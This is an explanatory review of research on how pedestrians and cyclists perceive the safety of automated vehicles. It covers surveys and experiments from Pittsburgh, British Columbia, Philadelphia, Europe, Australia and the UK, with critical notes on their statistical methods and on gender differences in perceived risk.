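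In both groups, people who expected fewer injuries or approved of the tests tended to feel safer. All three answers may express much the same general attitude. One of the estimates is unusable. Among people whose opinion had not changed, the estimated odds of a higher safety rating were about 350 million times greater for those who expected automated vehicles to make injuries and deaths "significantly better" than for those who expected "significantly worse". Only six of the 442 people chose "significantly worse". When a comparison group is that small and its members answer nearly alike, the model can produce a coefficient of almost any size.

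The survey also gives too little support for two of the paper's practical conclusions. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha argue that positive information can offset the effect of news about a crash, but BikePGH did not show respondents any positive information. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha also recommend making companies report safety incidents as a way to build confidence in them, although they treat a person's support for such a rule as a sign of low confidence. People who wanted compulsory reporting did feel less safe, with an average rating of 3.6 against 4.4 among those who opposed it, but nobody tested whether introducing the rule would make them feel safer.

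Asadi-Shekari, Saadi and Cools (2022), in *Applying Machine Learning to Explore Feelings about Sharing the Road*, used the 2019 answers to predict who fully approved of testing on public streets. Their machine-learning method, which combines many small decision trees, correctly classified about 80% of respondents from four answers: the expected effect on injuries, felt safety near the cars, the reaction to Herzberg's death and the view on a 25 mph limit. Guessing "does not approve" every time would have been right for about 53%, since a little over 47% approved. The reaction to the crash therefore helps to predict support for testing, although this is again one attitude predicting another. Rahman, Dey and Ashraf (2024), in *Perceptions of vulnerable roadway users on autonomous vehicle regulations*, found much stronger support for making companies share data than for the other restrictions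 in the survey.

A 2021 paper by Rahman and several co-authors sorted the written comments by theme and found more positive opinions than negative ones. Some negative comments were about danger and distrust, but others complained of slow, overcautious driving and disruptive manoeuvres, so a cyclist might rate a test car as perfectly safe and still not want it on the road. When researchers scored the comments for how safe the writer seemed to feel, the scores differed significantly from the ratings that the same people had ticked. This is a reason for some caution about the models above, most of which use the ticked ratings.

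The most recent reanalysis, Bedekar's *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), misidentifies its data as a survey of more than 1,200 people that the Pittsburgh Department of Transportation conducted in 2021. The government catalogue entry it cites describes BikePGH's survey, the variables match the 2019 questionnaire, and the respondents in its tables add up to 787, eight fewer than BikePGH's 795.

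The mistake affects Bedekar's finding that people felt most comfortable where there was infrastructure for both cyclists and pedestrians. This result appears to be based on answers to the questions about whether people had met an automated vehicle while cycling and while walking. If so, it shows that people who had met the cars both on a bicycle and on foot felt safest, which is the familiar association between experience and feeling safe rather than an effect of infrastructure.

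Some of Bedekar's averages are still usable. Respondents aged 18 to 24 gave automated vehicles an average of 4.1 out of 5, and those aged 55 to 64 gave them 3.5, though the younger group had only 33 people. The average was 4.0 among people who called themselves extremely familiar with the technology and 2.8 among those not at all familiar with it. Bedekar also reports that 52% of respondents were women and that men knew more about the technology and encountered the cars more often. Those claims cannot come from the 2019 answers because BikePGH's data do not include gender, as Asadi-Shekari and colleagues note.

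## The British Columbia experiment on the effect of calling a car self-driving

Someone who feels uneasy near an automated vehicle may be reacting to the way it drives or to the idea that nobody is driving it. Most studies, including the Pittsburgh ratings, can't separate the two, because automated vehicles often brake and pull away differently from other cars and many carry visible sensors.

One solution is to keep the driving the same and change only the car's appearance. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, showing 61 people aged 18 to 27 computer-generated videos of an approaching car with either a driver or an empty seat. Some of the empty cars had a text label identifying them as automated, either alone or with a radar unit on the roof. Braking affected viewers' decisions to cross far more than the car's appearance did. The label and the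 radar held viewers' attention for longer but had no significant effect on those decisions, which are not a direct measure of how safe viewers felt.

Gill and colleagues, the critics of the Phoenix survey, also kept the car's appearance the same and changed only what they told people about it.

### Eight clips and a cover story

The survey ran online from October 22 to December 12, 2021. The researchers advertised it to British Columbia residents on Facebook and Instagram as a survey about crosswalks, without mentioning automation, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about it. After exclusions, 1,133 participants remained. Each watched the same eight clips, 7 to 17 seconds long, of a pedestrian and a car at Vancouver crosswalks without traffic lights. All the cars were dark, recent sedans with human drivers. For each participant, the survey described the car as a "self-driving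 vehicle" in four randomly chosen clips and as a "regular vehicle" in the other four.

The cover story appears in the full project report, *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles*, by Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2023). Participants read that university engineers had fitted several cars with self-driving equipment and that a driver was on board to take over in an emergency. The experiment therefore measured reactions to a supervised car. A story about empty cars might have produced a larger bias, since only 11% of people in the same survey agreed with letting automated vehicles operate without anyone in the driver's seat.

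After each clip, participants rated from −10 to 10 how much they agreed that the pedestrian felt comfortable and that the risk of injury was low. They also rated two statements about whether the car yielded and whether it should have, and these ratings were combined into one score for yielding.

Nearly everyone believed the story. When the researchers revealed the deception, 102 people said they had not been fooled, but 60 of them had already reported differences between the "self-driving" and regular cars. The researchers excluded the other 42 and analysed the responses of the remaining 1,091 people.

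Seventy percent of participants said that the "self-driving" cars had behaved differently. They may have seen a real difference, because each person saw four clips under one label and four different clips under the other, and one set could easily have contained worse driving. The researchers shuffled the labels, so such differences cancel out across the sample, but they make it hard to measure any one person's bias.

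### From rating points to seconds

The statistical model behind the results can be written as

rating = bT + c + p + dL + error

T is the passing time, the gap in seconds between one party leaving the spot where their paths cross and the other reaching it. The weight b is how many points an extra second adds to the rating. The term c adjusts for the clip, and p adjusts for how generously the person rates everything. L is 1 if the person was told that the car drove itself and 0 if not, so d is that person's autonomy bias in points.

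An extra passing time of −d/b seconds would cancel the bias. For comfort, the average bias was −0.45 points and each extra second added 1.12 points, so a car described as self-driving would have to leave about 0.4 extra seconds (0.45/1.12) to seem as comfortable as a regular one.

| Rating | Average bias (points) | Gain per extra second (points) | Extra time to offset the average bias | Extra time to offset the bias of 85% of people |
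|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | −0.35 | 1.40 | 0.25 s | 2.2 s |
| Safety | −0.20 | 1.75 | 0.11 s | 2.4 s |
| Comfort | −0.45 | 1.12 | 0.40 s | 3.7 s |

All three averages are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are small on a scale 20 points wide. The figure for safety is only about a tenth of a second. In earlier research at the same crosswalks, Gill and colleagues found that a human-driven car had to leave 1.2 seconds more than a bicycle for pedestrians to seem equally comfortable. That difference is about three times the effect of calling a car self-driving.

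The conversion between points and seconds is less certain than it looks in the table. Each clip has only one passing time, and the model also includes a separate adjustment for each clip. The ratings alone can't separate the effect of a clip's timing from the effect of everything else in it, so the value of b depends partly on how the researchers set up the model.

### How much people really differ

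The last column gives the individual bias that only the most negative 15% of participants fall below. On this basis, Gill and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles leave pedestrians at least 3.7 seconds more than human drivers do. They also divide the population by whether a person's bias is worth at least one second either way, which gives 41% sceptics, who are biased against automated vehicles, 34% optimists, who are biased in their favour, and 25% in between.

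However, each person's bias was estimated from only eight ratings. For comfort, the individual estimates had a standard deviation of 3.84 points and a typical standard error of 3.16 points, so most of the variance is measurement error. Subtracting the error variance leaves a true standard deviation of roughly 2 points, or 1.8 seconds. If people's biases follow a bell curve, offsetting them for 85% of the population would take about 2.3 seconds rather than 3.7. The same correction for safety lowers the figure from 2.4 seconds to about 1.3.

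The division into three groups is even less reliable. If everyone in British Columbia had the same bias of −0.4 seconds, measurement error alone would sort them into about 42% sceptics, 32% optimists and 27% in between, which is almost the published split. People probably do differ, since 13.5% of the individual comfort estimates were significantly different from zero, when chance would produce about 5%. But the experiment can't establish how many people belong in each group, and Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it had little power to measure individuals. Measurement error affects the averages less, because errors in both directions largely cancel out across a thousand people.

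Even 2.3 seconds is long at a crosswalk, since every passing time in the clips was under four seconds. A car that waited that much longer might also irritate the drivers behind it or confuse the pedestrian, but the clips included no such car.

### Men, enthusiasm and familiarity

The researchers tested whether 14 traits predicted autonomy bias. Only gender, comfort with new technology and feelings about the development of automated vehicles were statistically significant. The bias in comfort was about 0.9 seconds smaller for people at the most enthusiastic end of the scale than for those at the most anxious end.

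The self-driving label lowered men's ratings more than other participants' ratings, although men were more enthusiastic about automated vehicles. The researchers had expected the reverse. With other traits held equal, the gap was 0.47 seconds for comfort and 0.38 seconds for safety. The comparison group is everyone who did not identify solely as a man, because only six participants were non-binary.

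This is consistent with the finding that women in Phoenix felt less safe, since women may feel less safe near all traffic and still react less to the word "self-driving". To explain the men's ratings, Gill and colleagues suggest that men may have expected more of the technology and been disappointed, or that they may be used to drivers giving way to them and doubt that a computer would. They also suggest that men may overstate their enthusiasm when asked about it directly.

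This unexpected result needs repeating, and it may be too early to explain it. Its p-value is 0.035, and if none of the 14 traits had any effect, there would still be about a 50% chance that at least one would appear significant at the usual 5% level.

Age and walking, cycling and driving habits did not significantly predict the bias. The journal article describes younger participants as significantly more negative in their ratings, but the project report gives a p-value of 0.63 for age. The article also says that the bias improves with familiarity, but the direct effect of familiarity was not significant (p = 0.22). People who knew more about automated vehicles were more enthusiastic, and enthusiastic people were less biased. This indirect link between attitudes is not evidence about meeting the vehicles on the street, because British Columbia did not allow them on public roads at the time.

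### Why a crossing can seem safe but uncomfortable

The label lowered comfort ratings by about twice as many points as it lowered safety ratings. Some of that difference may be chance, but the two ratings measure different things. A car rolling slowly through a crosswalk can be unlikely to hit anyone and still make the person waiting there tense.

Participants' written comments suggest how the label might add to that tension. In *Rules Versus Risk*, Bardutz, Bigazzi and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,783 comments from 470 people in the same experiment. They statistically grouped words that often occur together into topics, then compared how often each topic came up under the two labels.

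People judged "self-driving" cars more by whether they obeyed the rules and human drivers more by whether they put anyone at risk. In cases where a car passed before a pedestrian had stepped out, one comment was "The vehicle was not obliged to yield to the pedestrian," which was typical of a topic more common under the "self-driving" label. Another was "There was no danger to the pedestrian here," from a topic more common for regular cars. Commenters also put more responsibility on pedestrians to be alert and cautious when they believed a computer was driving.

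People who think a pedestrian has to be more watchful around an automated vehicle could reasonably rate the crossing as less comfortable without thinking an injury is more likely. Similarly, a rolling stop may seem harmless when a human is driving but worrying when a computer is, because it suggests the computer doesn't follow its instructions.

The comments aren't a direct test of this explanation. When people complained that the car had not made a complete stop, they tended to rate both comfort and safety slightly lower, by almost the same amount. The differences between labels were also small. For example, the odds of people discussing a complete stop were 4.6% higher when they thought the car was driving itself.

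### Asking pedestrians outright

Pedestrians can be much more negative when researchers ask them directly about driverless cars. For *Pedestrians’ Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars*, Guerra, Dong and Daziano (2023) surveyed 1,003 people in the Philadelphia and Seattle areas for the University of Pennsylvania in spring 2023. Respondents first read that driverless cars can stop automatically for pedestrians. About half still said they felt less safe as pedestrians with driverless cars on the road than with conventional ones, and only about 14% felt safer. Among people who followed the technology closely, about a third felt safer.

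In the same survey, respondents were randomly assigned to imagine a street where none, half or all of the cars were driverless. Each chose 12 times between crossing mid-block and walking to the nearest traffic lights, with varying traffic, lighting and road widths. If driverless cars frightened respondents as much as their direct answers suggest, those assigned to the all-driverless street should have been more reluctant to cross mid-block.

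The results show no clear sign of this. Each additional lane reduced the odds of crossing mid-block by 40% when no cars were driverless and by 48% when all were. Poor visibility reduced them by 37% and 52% respectively. These differences suggest greater caution around driverless cars, but neither is large enough to rule out chance. In a later journal version, *Will automated vehicles encourage more jaywalking?*, Dong, Guerra and Daziano (2024) emphasise the opposite possibility, that driverless cars would embolden people to cross in light traffic and good visibility. The 2023 report provides little evidence for that either. The odds of crossing mid-block were 2.0 times as high in light traffic as in heavy traffic when no cars were driverless, and 2.2 times as high when all were.

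These results do not support the British Columbia finding on gender either. Men's willingness to cross mid-block did not fall relative to women's as the share of driverless cars rose, although it should have if men were more biased against automation. The difference between the sexes was not significant in any of the three scenarios.

Both experiments found small effects when people judged or imagined a particular crossing, while people in Philadelphia and Seattle answered the general question very negatively. A general question probably measures attitudes to the technology, whereas someone deciding whether to cross has to consider the gap in traffic. The general answers are a poor guide to how uneasy someone will feel at a particular crossing.

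### From a stranger's crossing to one's own

The British Columbia participants watched overhead footage of a stranger and judged how that person felt, rather than rating their own safety. According to the cover story, the cars had no markings identifying them as self-driving, so the pedestrian could not have known that a computer was in control. The label should therefore have made no difference to the pedestrian's comfort. Participants must have drawn on their own unease or thought that the "self-driving" cars drove worse.

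The bias could be larger on a real street, because the viewer would be at risk. It could be smaller if people concentrate on the car's speed and braking, as Lyu and colleagues' viewers did.

Recruiting through social media is a smaller problem for the average bias, because the researchers assigned the labels at random, than for applying the result to the whole province. University graduates made up 55% of the participants but 25% of the population. The researchers weighted the answers for education, race and rural residence, but had no population figures for interest in technology. If the sample was keener on technology than the population, the true average bias would be more negative than −0.4 seconds.

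The bias may also differ between countries. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, summarises a 2022 survey by Zhao and others in which 493 Australians reported less risk and more trust when crossing in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones.

In 2021, most participants could only guess what a self-driving car looked like. A few recognized the deception because the sedans had no visible sensors. Many more people would notice the missing sensors today in a city with robotaxis, so researchers repeating the experiment there would need footage of cars that either a person or a computer could plausibly be driving.

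## Whether cyclists feel less safe than pedestrians in European and Australian studies

Everyone crossing the road in the British Columbia clips was on foot. A pedestrian usually meets a car at a crossing, sees it coming and can wait until it stops. A cyclist on a road without a bike lane shares the lane with cars for the whole trip, and most of them come from behind. Cyclists also can't stop or step aside as easily, and a slight wobble is more dangerous when a car is passing. How safe an overtaking car feels therefore depends heavily on how much room it leaves, which some Pittsburgh cyclists had complained about.

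Li, Afghari and colleagues (2023), in *Cyclists perception and self-reported behaviour towards interacting with fully automated vehicles*, describe tailgating and the opening doors of parked cars, two more problems that pedestrians seldom have. Automation could reduce tailgating, since some drivers do it to harass cyclists, but a passenger can still open a door without looking. Al-Taie (2025) writes in *Overcoming Critical Interface Design Challenges for Automated Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction* that cyclists also rely on social contact with drivers to settle who gets the space. That contact is lost when there is no driver, although this matters less when the car is behind the cyclist, who couldn't see a driver's face anyway.

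Automation could therefore make cycling feel either safer or less safe, and studies of cyclists provide evidence for both. Most studies that compare cyclists with pedestrians don't find that cyclists feel less safe, even though people in Phoenix ranked cycling last.

### What cyclists expect from automated cars

Luger-Bazinger, Hollauf and colleagues (2023) surveyed 889 cyclists in Austria and Germany in early 2021 for *Perceptions and attitudes of bicyclists towards self-driving cars*. The cyclists were recruited through online cycling communities. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), they gave an average answer of 3.4 to "As a bicyclist, I would consider self-driving cars as safe" and almost the same to a statement about trusting the cars. They were more negative about existing traffic. More than 40% disagreed that they felt safe in it as cyclists, and 54% disagreed that they felt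 seen. These answers aren't quite comparable, because the statements about self-driving cars concern one type of car, while the others concern how it feels to ride among all cars.

Men, younger people and people with a greater affinity for technology rated automated cars higher on both safety and trust. The researchers measured affinity with four questions about how readily people engage with technology. Men averaged 17.4 out of 24 and women 14.1, so including affinity in the regression probably shrinks the gender coefficient. Gender, age and affinity together explained only a small part of the variation in the ratings.

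In Australia, Li, Afghari and colleagues found a gender difference in the other direction among 314 cyclists. Men gave automated vehicles lower ratings for how well they would detect and respond to people, and for how well they would fit into existing traffic. These correlations were weak (−0.11 and −0.16, respectively). The men were also older than the women, and older cyclists were less positive. When the published correlations are adjusted for age, only the one for fitting into traffic remains statistically significant. Australian men and women hardly differed in trust, which did differ by gender in the Austrian and German survey, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

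Luger-Bazinger and colleagues then held online discussions with 19 frequent cyclists, 15 men and four women, chosen for their high affinity for technology. Even these cyclists had reservations about automated cars, and wanted them to identify themselves, obey the rules and confirm that they had detected the cyclist. One said that a car identifying itself as autonomous "makes me feel a bit more secure". In the survey, women were keener than men to know whether a car was driving itself (4.0 against 3.5 out of 5). This doesn't necessarily mean they would find the answer reassuring, because someone who distrusts automated cars also has a good reason to want to recognise them.

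The discussion group and the survey respondents disagreed about warnings. In the survey, 46% thought a warning would work best on the bicycle itself, for example through vibrating grips. Members of the group worried that such equipment would cost money and exclude people without it, when much of the appeal of a bicycle is that almost anyone can use one.

Cyclists' desire for confirmation makes sense given how little they expect drivers to notice them. Hagenzieker, van der Kint and colleagues (2019), in *Interactions between cyclists and automated vehicles*, tested whether cyclists expect more from a computer. They showed 35 people in the Netherlands photographs of ten encounters with a car, taken from a cyclist's position. Each photograph came in three otherwise identical versions, with a "self-driving" sign on the car's roof, the same words on its side, or no marking. Participants rated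 how sure they were that the car had noticed them and that it would stop.

Participants were no more confident that the automated cars had noticed them. When they went through the photographs a second time, they became more confident that those cars would stop. The photographs never showed whether a car stopped, so participants may simply have got used to the idea.

The study had only 35 participants, so the researchers could have missed a small difference. Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018), in *Cyclists’ expectations when encountering automated vehicles*, gave a shorter version of the test online to 607 people in 15 countries. They analysed three scenes in which a car was about to turn right across the path of a cyclist who had priority. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants' average confidence that the car had noticed them was 4.97 when it had "self-driving" written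 on its door and bonnet, and 4.75 when it was unmarked. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and both averages are below the middle of the scale.

What participants read beforehand made more difference. The researchers gave each person a negative, neutral or positive description of automated vehicles. The marked car scored 0.16 points lower than the unmarked car after the negative description, but 0.46 points higher after the neutral one and 0.38 points higher after the positive one. A few sentences reversed the result, which suggests that most participants had no firm opinion about how well these cars detect cyclists.

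The same thing happened in a Dutch experiment with animated videos, *Cyclists’ intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections* (2020). Participants had the right of way, but they yielded to automated cars more often after watching a negative video about the technology than after watching a positive one. Those who trusted automated vehicles less were also more inclined to slow down.

Cyclists' expectations also vary with the situation. In a 2017 survey by Rodrígues, which Li, Afghari and colleagues summarise, cyclists said they would feel safer sharing the road with small automated shuttles than with conventional vehicles, but they preferred conventional vehicles at junctions without traffic lights.

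### Cars coming from behind

Oskina, Farah and colleagues (2023) studied how cyclists feel when a car follows or overtakes them, which photographs of junctions can't show. In *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist*, 25 people with an average age of 25 rode a bicycle along a closed 200-metre street in Delft while a Toyota Prius came up behind them. The car either stayed three metres back or followed for 20 seconds and then overtook, leaving a gap of 1.5 or 3.5 metres. Before each ride, the researchers told the cyclist that the car was either driving itself or driven by a person, and they put a "self-driving" sticker on its side for the "automated" rides, but a person always drove it.

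After each ride, cyclists rated from 0 to 100 how much risk they had felt. The table shows how much each kind of encounter added to the rating compared with riding alone, adjusted for trust, cycling speed and type of roadside.

| Manoeuvre | Told the car was automated | Told a person was driving |
|---|---|---|
| Following | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Overtaking | 5.9 | 4.3 |

Oskina and colleagues conclude that calling the car automated made overtaking feel riskier, but not following. Their numbers don't support this contrast. The label raised perceived risk by about two points in both cases, slightly more for following than for overtaking, and the uncertainty is larger than these increases. Cyclists did rate automated overtaking as significantly riskier than both automated and human following, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the label because the manoeuvre changes in both.

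The evidence on passing distance is stronger. Cyclists felt significantly less at risk when the car left 3.5 metres than when it left 1.5 metres, whether or not it was labelled as automated. When they later named what had influenced their ratings, passing distance made up 31% of the answers, the car's size and noise 24%, its speed 20%, and whether it was automated 15%.

The longer the car followed cyclists, the more they sped up and looked over their shoulders, and some lost their balance or drifted towards the kerb. A single rating at the end of the ride may not capture these reactions. An automated car that waits behind a cyclist for a safe gap could therefore cause some of the unease that waiting is meant to prevent. The researchers also report that cyclists moved towards the kerb and sped up while the car overtook, but only by about a centimetre and 0.1 km/h on average.

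If following and overtaking are the problem, a separate bike lane should help more than any change to the car. *Optimizing urban road cross-section’s design to accommodate safe autonomous vehicle-cyclist interactions* (2026) describes a test of this in which 50 people rode a bicycle simulator on virtual streets where none, half or all of the cars were automated. Some streets had only bicycle symbols painted in the traffic lane, and others had separate bike lanes of different widths and colours.

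In the shared lane, automated cars significantly reduced comfort and increased stress, and cyclists felt no safer. In the separate lanes, ratings improved slightly when cars were automated, but not significantly. Separation from traffic affected perceived safety, comfort and stress more than any other factor tested. Some of the simulated streets had only human-driven cars, which provided the baseline missing from the Phoenix research. The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence here that automation itself can make cycling feel worse.

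It also conflicts with the Pittsburgh surveys, in which people felt safer near automated vehicles than near human drivers. This may be because a simulator is unlikely to include the bad drivers Pittsburgh respondents probably had in mind.

In a 2018 survey by Blau and others, cyclists' usual preference for separate lanes was stronger when the cars were automated, as Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022) note in *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*.

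### Cyclists and pedestrians side by side

Parkin and colleagues ran one of the few trials to show cyclists, pedestrians and drivers the same automated vehicle. They recruited 134 people according to how they mainly travelled. On closed campus roads in Bristol, a converted Land Rover with a safety driver aboard drove over a zebra crossing, overtook a parked car and turned right into a side road. Sometimes it had to give way to a researcher on a bicycle or on foot. After each manoeuvre, participants rated their trust in the vehicle from 0 to 10. They also took part in a simulated version of the trial. The averages below combine the published ratings for all seven situations.

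| Average trust out of 10 | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| In the simulator | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

The groups did not differ significantly in any situation. Parkin and colleagues conclude that public information about automated vehicles need not differ for cyclists, pedestrians and drivers.

The road results come from only 33 cyclists, 27 pedestrians and 35 drivers, which is weak support for concluding that the groups feel equally safe. In any one situation, the difference between cyclists and pedestrians has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so a real gap of half a point could easily go undetected. In the simulator, cyclists gave the lowest rating, or tied for it, in all seven situations. The same people rated all seven, so the results aren't independent, but they are little reason to think the groups feel the same.

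The trial also removed most of what makes cycling different from walking. For safety and insurance reasons, the cyclists pushed their bicycles along the pavement instead of riding near the vehicle, and watched it give way to someone else. The drivers sat inside it. In the simulator, everyone sat in the car, with a bicycle on a rack at the back to help the cyclists stay in role. Cyclists and pedestrians therefore judged the same car from the same place, and it would have been surprising if they had disagreed much.

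The road and simulator results differed in some details. On the road, trust rose from 7.7 to 8.2 when the vehicle had to wait for an oncoming cyclist before overtaking the parked car, perhaps because watching it wait was reassuring. In the simulator, the cyclist made no difference to trust during this manoeuvre but raised it when the car was turning into the side road. The simulator score for the empty zebra crossing was oddly low, at 7.3. This was always the first event, and the car's noisy acceleration at the start seems to have startled people. Parkin and colleagues reasonably warn against relying on simulators alone, and this warning also applies to the 2026 bicycle study.

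A larger survey did find differences, and pedestrians were the least willing group. In *Sharing roads with automated vehicles*, Li, Kaye and colleagues (2023) questioned 456 pedestrians, 339 cyclists and 410 drivers in Queensland, Australia, about vehicles that could drive themselves anywhere. Answers ran from 1 to 7, and higher scores were more favourable.

| Average score out of 7 | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Drivers |
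|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share the road | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| General attitude to sharing it | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| How easy sharing it would be | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The researchers suggest that Australian cyclists, whom motorists often harass, may welcome cars without human drivers. That is plausible, but the two groups answered different questions. Pedestrians were asked about crossing in front of an automated vehicle, while cyclists were asked about riding on a road where such vehicles were present. Crossing in front of a car is about the most exposed thing a pedestrian does, and a cyclist could imagine a much milder encounter, so the survey may have compared situations with different levels of risk. Willingness also isn't the same as feeling safe: pedestrians expected sharing the road to be easy but were the least willing to do it.

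The cyclists also differed from the other groups in ways unrelated to cycling. About 60% of the cyclists had a university degree and 65% were men, compared with 33% and 48% of the pedestrians. These cyclists are probably largely the same people as the 314 Australian cyclists in the other survey, because the two papers cite the same ethics approval and the samples are almost identical in age and gender. Of those 314, 254 responded through social media or university mailing lists.

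The third comparison concerns shared spaces, where people and vehicles have to work out who goes first because there are no traffic controls. In *Factors influencing the perception of safety for pedestrians and cyclists*, Brill, Kumar Debnath and colleagues (2024) asked 254 cyclists and pedestrians in Australia and the UK how willing they would be to cross in front of an automated vehicle, and how secure and relaxed they would feel. Both groups gave better ratings when the vehicle had an external display or signal to communicate with them. Older people and UK residents gave worse ratings.

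Brill and colleagues looked at what affected each group's ratings rather than which group felt safer. Among pedestrians, men felt less safe than women, another exception to the usual gender pattern. Pedestrians who didn't cycle regularly also felt less safe than those who did. People who cycle may therefore be more confident near automated vehicles even when walking, which matters for comparisons of cyclists with pedestrians.

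### Comparing people and comparing activities

The Phoenix respondents ranked driving near an automated vehicle first, walking second and cycling last, according to Li, Afghari and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the Bristol result, because people in Phoenix judged several activities, while each person in Bristol judged the vehicle from the viewpoint of their usual way of travelling.

A simple model of a safety rating shows why this matters:

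rating = person + activity + error

"Person" is how confident someone generally feels near automated vehicles, and "activity" is how safe walking or cycling feels to people on average. When the same people rate both activities, the person term cancels out and the difference is

A(cycling) − A(walking)

where A is the activity term. When cyclists rate cycling and pedestrians rate walking, the difference becomes

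[P(cyclists) − P(pedestrians)] + [A(cycling) − A(walking)]

where P is the average person term in each group. If cyclists are more confident people, the first bracket is positive and can hide a negative second bracket. In the invented ratings below, the activity gap also varies between the groups, as it probably would in practice.

| Invented ratings out of 5 | Walking near automated vehicles | Cycling near automated vehicles |
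|---|---|---|
| People who mainly walk | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| People who mainly cycle | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Researchers who asked cyclists only about cycling and pedestrians only about walking would get 3.5 from both groups and find no difference. But if they asked both groups about both activities, they would find that even cyclists feel less safe cycling than walking.

People who find traffic too frightening tend not to cycle in it, which is a good reason to expect cyclists to be more confident. Brill and colleagues' result for pedestrians who also cycle fits this expectation. But many people who feel unsafe still cycle. Most of the Austrian and German cyclists rode at least several times a week, yet over 40% of the sample didn't feel safe in traffic.

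Asking everyone about both activities also gives a more precise answer. Suppose that 60 people's ratings vary about as much as those in Bristol, and that the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7 across people. The margin of error on the difference is then about 0.3 points if everyone rates both activities, and about 0.7 points if half rate each activity.

This method has its own weakness, because people who rate driving, walking and cycling one after another can see that the researcher is interested in the differences, and may exaggerate them. They may also repeat cycling's reputation for being dangerous without knowing much about how an automated car would behave around a cyclist. The gap in Phoenix could therefore be larger than the one the same people would feel on the street.

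Randomly assigning each person to rate just one activity would avoid both problems, because the groups would be equally confident on average and nobody would see the other questions. Li, Kaye and colleagues came close to this in Queensland. They gave the pedestrian questionnaire to half of the people who had driven but not cycled in the past year, and the driver questionnaire to the other half, so most of the people who answered as pedestrians were drivers. But they gave everyone who had cycled the cyclist questionnaire, so the cyclists and pedestrians they compared may have differed in confidence to begin with.

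Even the split among motorists may not have been random. The pedestrian group averaged 36 years old and the driver group 43. The pedestrian group included 59 people who had neither driven nor cycled. Even if all of them had been 18, the motorists in that group would still have been about four years younger on average than those in the driver group, a gap too large to be due to chance.

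## Why women often report feeling less safe than men

Women's and men's ratings are harder to compare than ratings of cycling and walking, because the same person can rate both cycling and walking, while women's and men's ratings come from different people. If women rate an automated vehicle as less safe than men do, they may be reacting to the vehicle itself, or they may see more danger in all traffic.

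Women felt less safe than men in Phoenix, and women in Austria and Germany rated automated cars as less safe than men did. Gill and colleagues report that in the 2017 survey by Deb and others, women were less willing than men to cross in front of an automated vehicle and thought sharing the road with one was less safe. Exceptions include some of the Australian results and the British Columbia experiment, where the word "self-driving" lowered men's ratings more than women's.

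Women may perceive more risk in general, feel more anxious about automated vehicles, or have less knowledge or experience of them. These explanations overlap, but surveys give some idea of how much each contributes.

### Ratings of ordinary traffic

*Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hulse, Xie and Galea, 2017) surveyed 925 UK adults online in 2016. Participants rated their risk of being harmed in an accident, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), for both automated cars and existing transport. Because 64% of the participants were men, the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

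On average, people rated automated cars as riskier than human-driven ones for passengers (3.18 vs. 2.90) but less risky for pedestrians (3.20 vs. 3.52). Men's and women's ratings contributed very differently to these two results.

| Average risk rating out of 7 | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near human-driven cars | 3.34 | 3.70 | 0.36 |
| Pedestrian near automated cars | 2.77 | 3.61 | 0.84 |
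| Passenger in a human-driven car | 2.73 | 3.06 | 0.33 |
| Passenger in an automated car | 2.79 | 3.54 | 0.75 |
| Passenger on a train with a driver | 1.51 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| Passenger on an automated train | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.48 |
| Riding a bicycle | 4.98 | 5.41 | 0.43 |

Women gave higher risk ratings than men for everything they rated. The gap was between 0.33 and 0.43 points for every form of transport controlled by a human, from trains to bicycles. A gap this consistent could mean that women perceive more risk or that men and women use the scale differently, but it has nothing to do with automation. It is a little under half of the 0.84-point gap for pedestrians near automated cars.

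The other 0.48 points come from how the ratings changed when the cars were automated. For pedestrians, men's average fell by 0.57 points and women's by only 0.09, so the finding that automated cars seem less risky to people on foot came almost entirely from men. Women's average for passengers rose by 0.48 points and men's by 0.06, so women account for almost all of the finding that automated cars seem riskier to passengers. A rough calculation from the published test suggests that the small fall in women's pedestrian ratings could be due to chance, but that the difference between the sexes is not.

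Hulse and colleagues suggest that people may expect an automated car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. This could explain why both men and women rated automation about 0.6 points more favourably from a pedestrian's perspective than from a passenger's. It can't explain why women rated automation about half a point less favourably than men from both perspectives.

Men's greater willingness to take risks doesn't explain the gender gap near automated cars either. In the survey, men reported being more likely to take risks such as crossing against a "don't walk" signal or speeding on a motorway. People more willing to take risks saw less danger in walking near human-driven cars, but they rated automated cars no differently from other people. The gender gap near automated cars remained significant after adjustment for age and risk-taking.

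Some of the gap may reflect uncertainty rather than fear. The middle of the scale, 4, meant "not sure", so a woman with no opinion about automated cars raised the average as if she thought them fairly risky. Asked about their general attitude, 52% of women and 39% of men were uncertain, while only 3% of each were opposed outright. If those extra 13% of women answered "not sure" instead of giving the men's average of 2.77, they would have raised the women's average by 0.16 points, about a third of the extra gap.

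Hulse and colleagues cite research suggesting that men will make decisions based on selective information, while women look for more detail first, which would fit these answers. They reject another theory, that people play down risks associated with their own group's identity. They argue that automated cars could also help isolated people and so appeal to those who care about equality. But they didn't measure anyone's values, so their survey can't rule the theory out.

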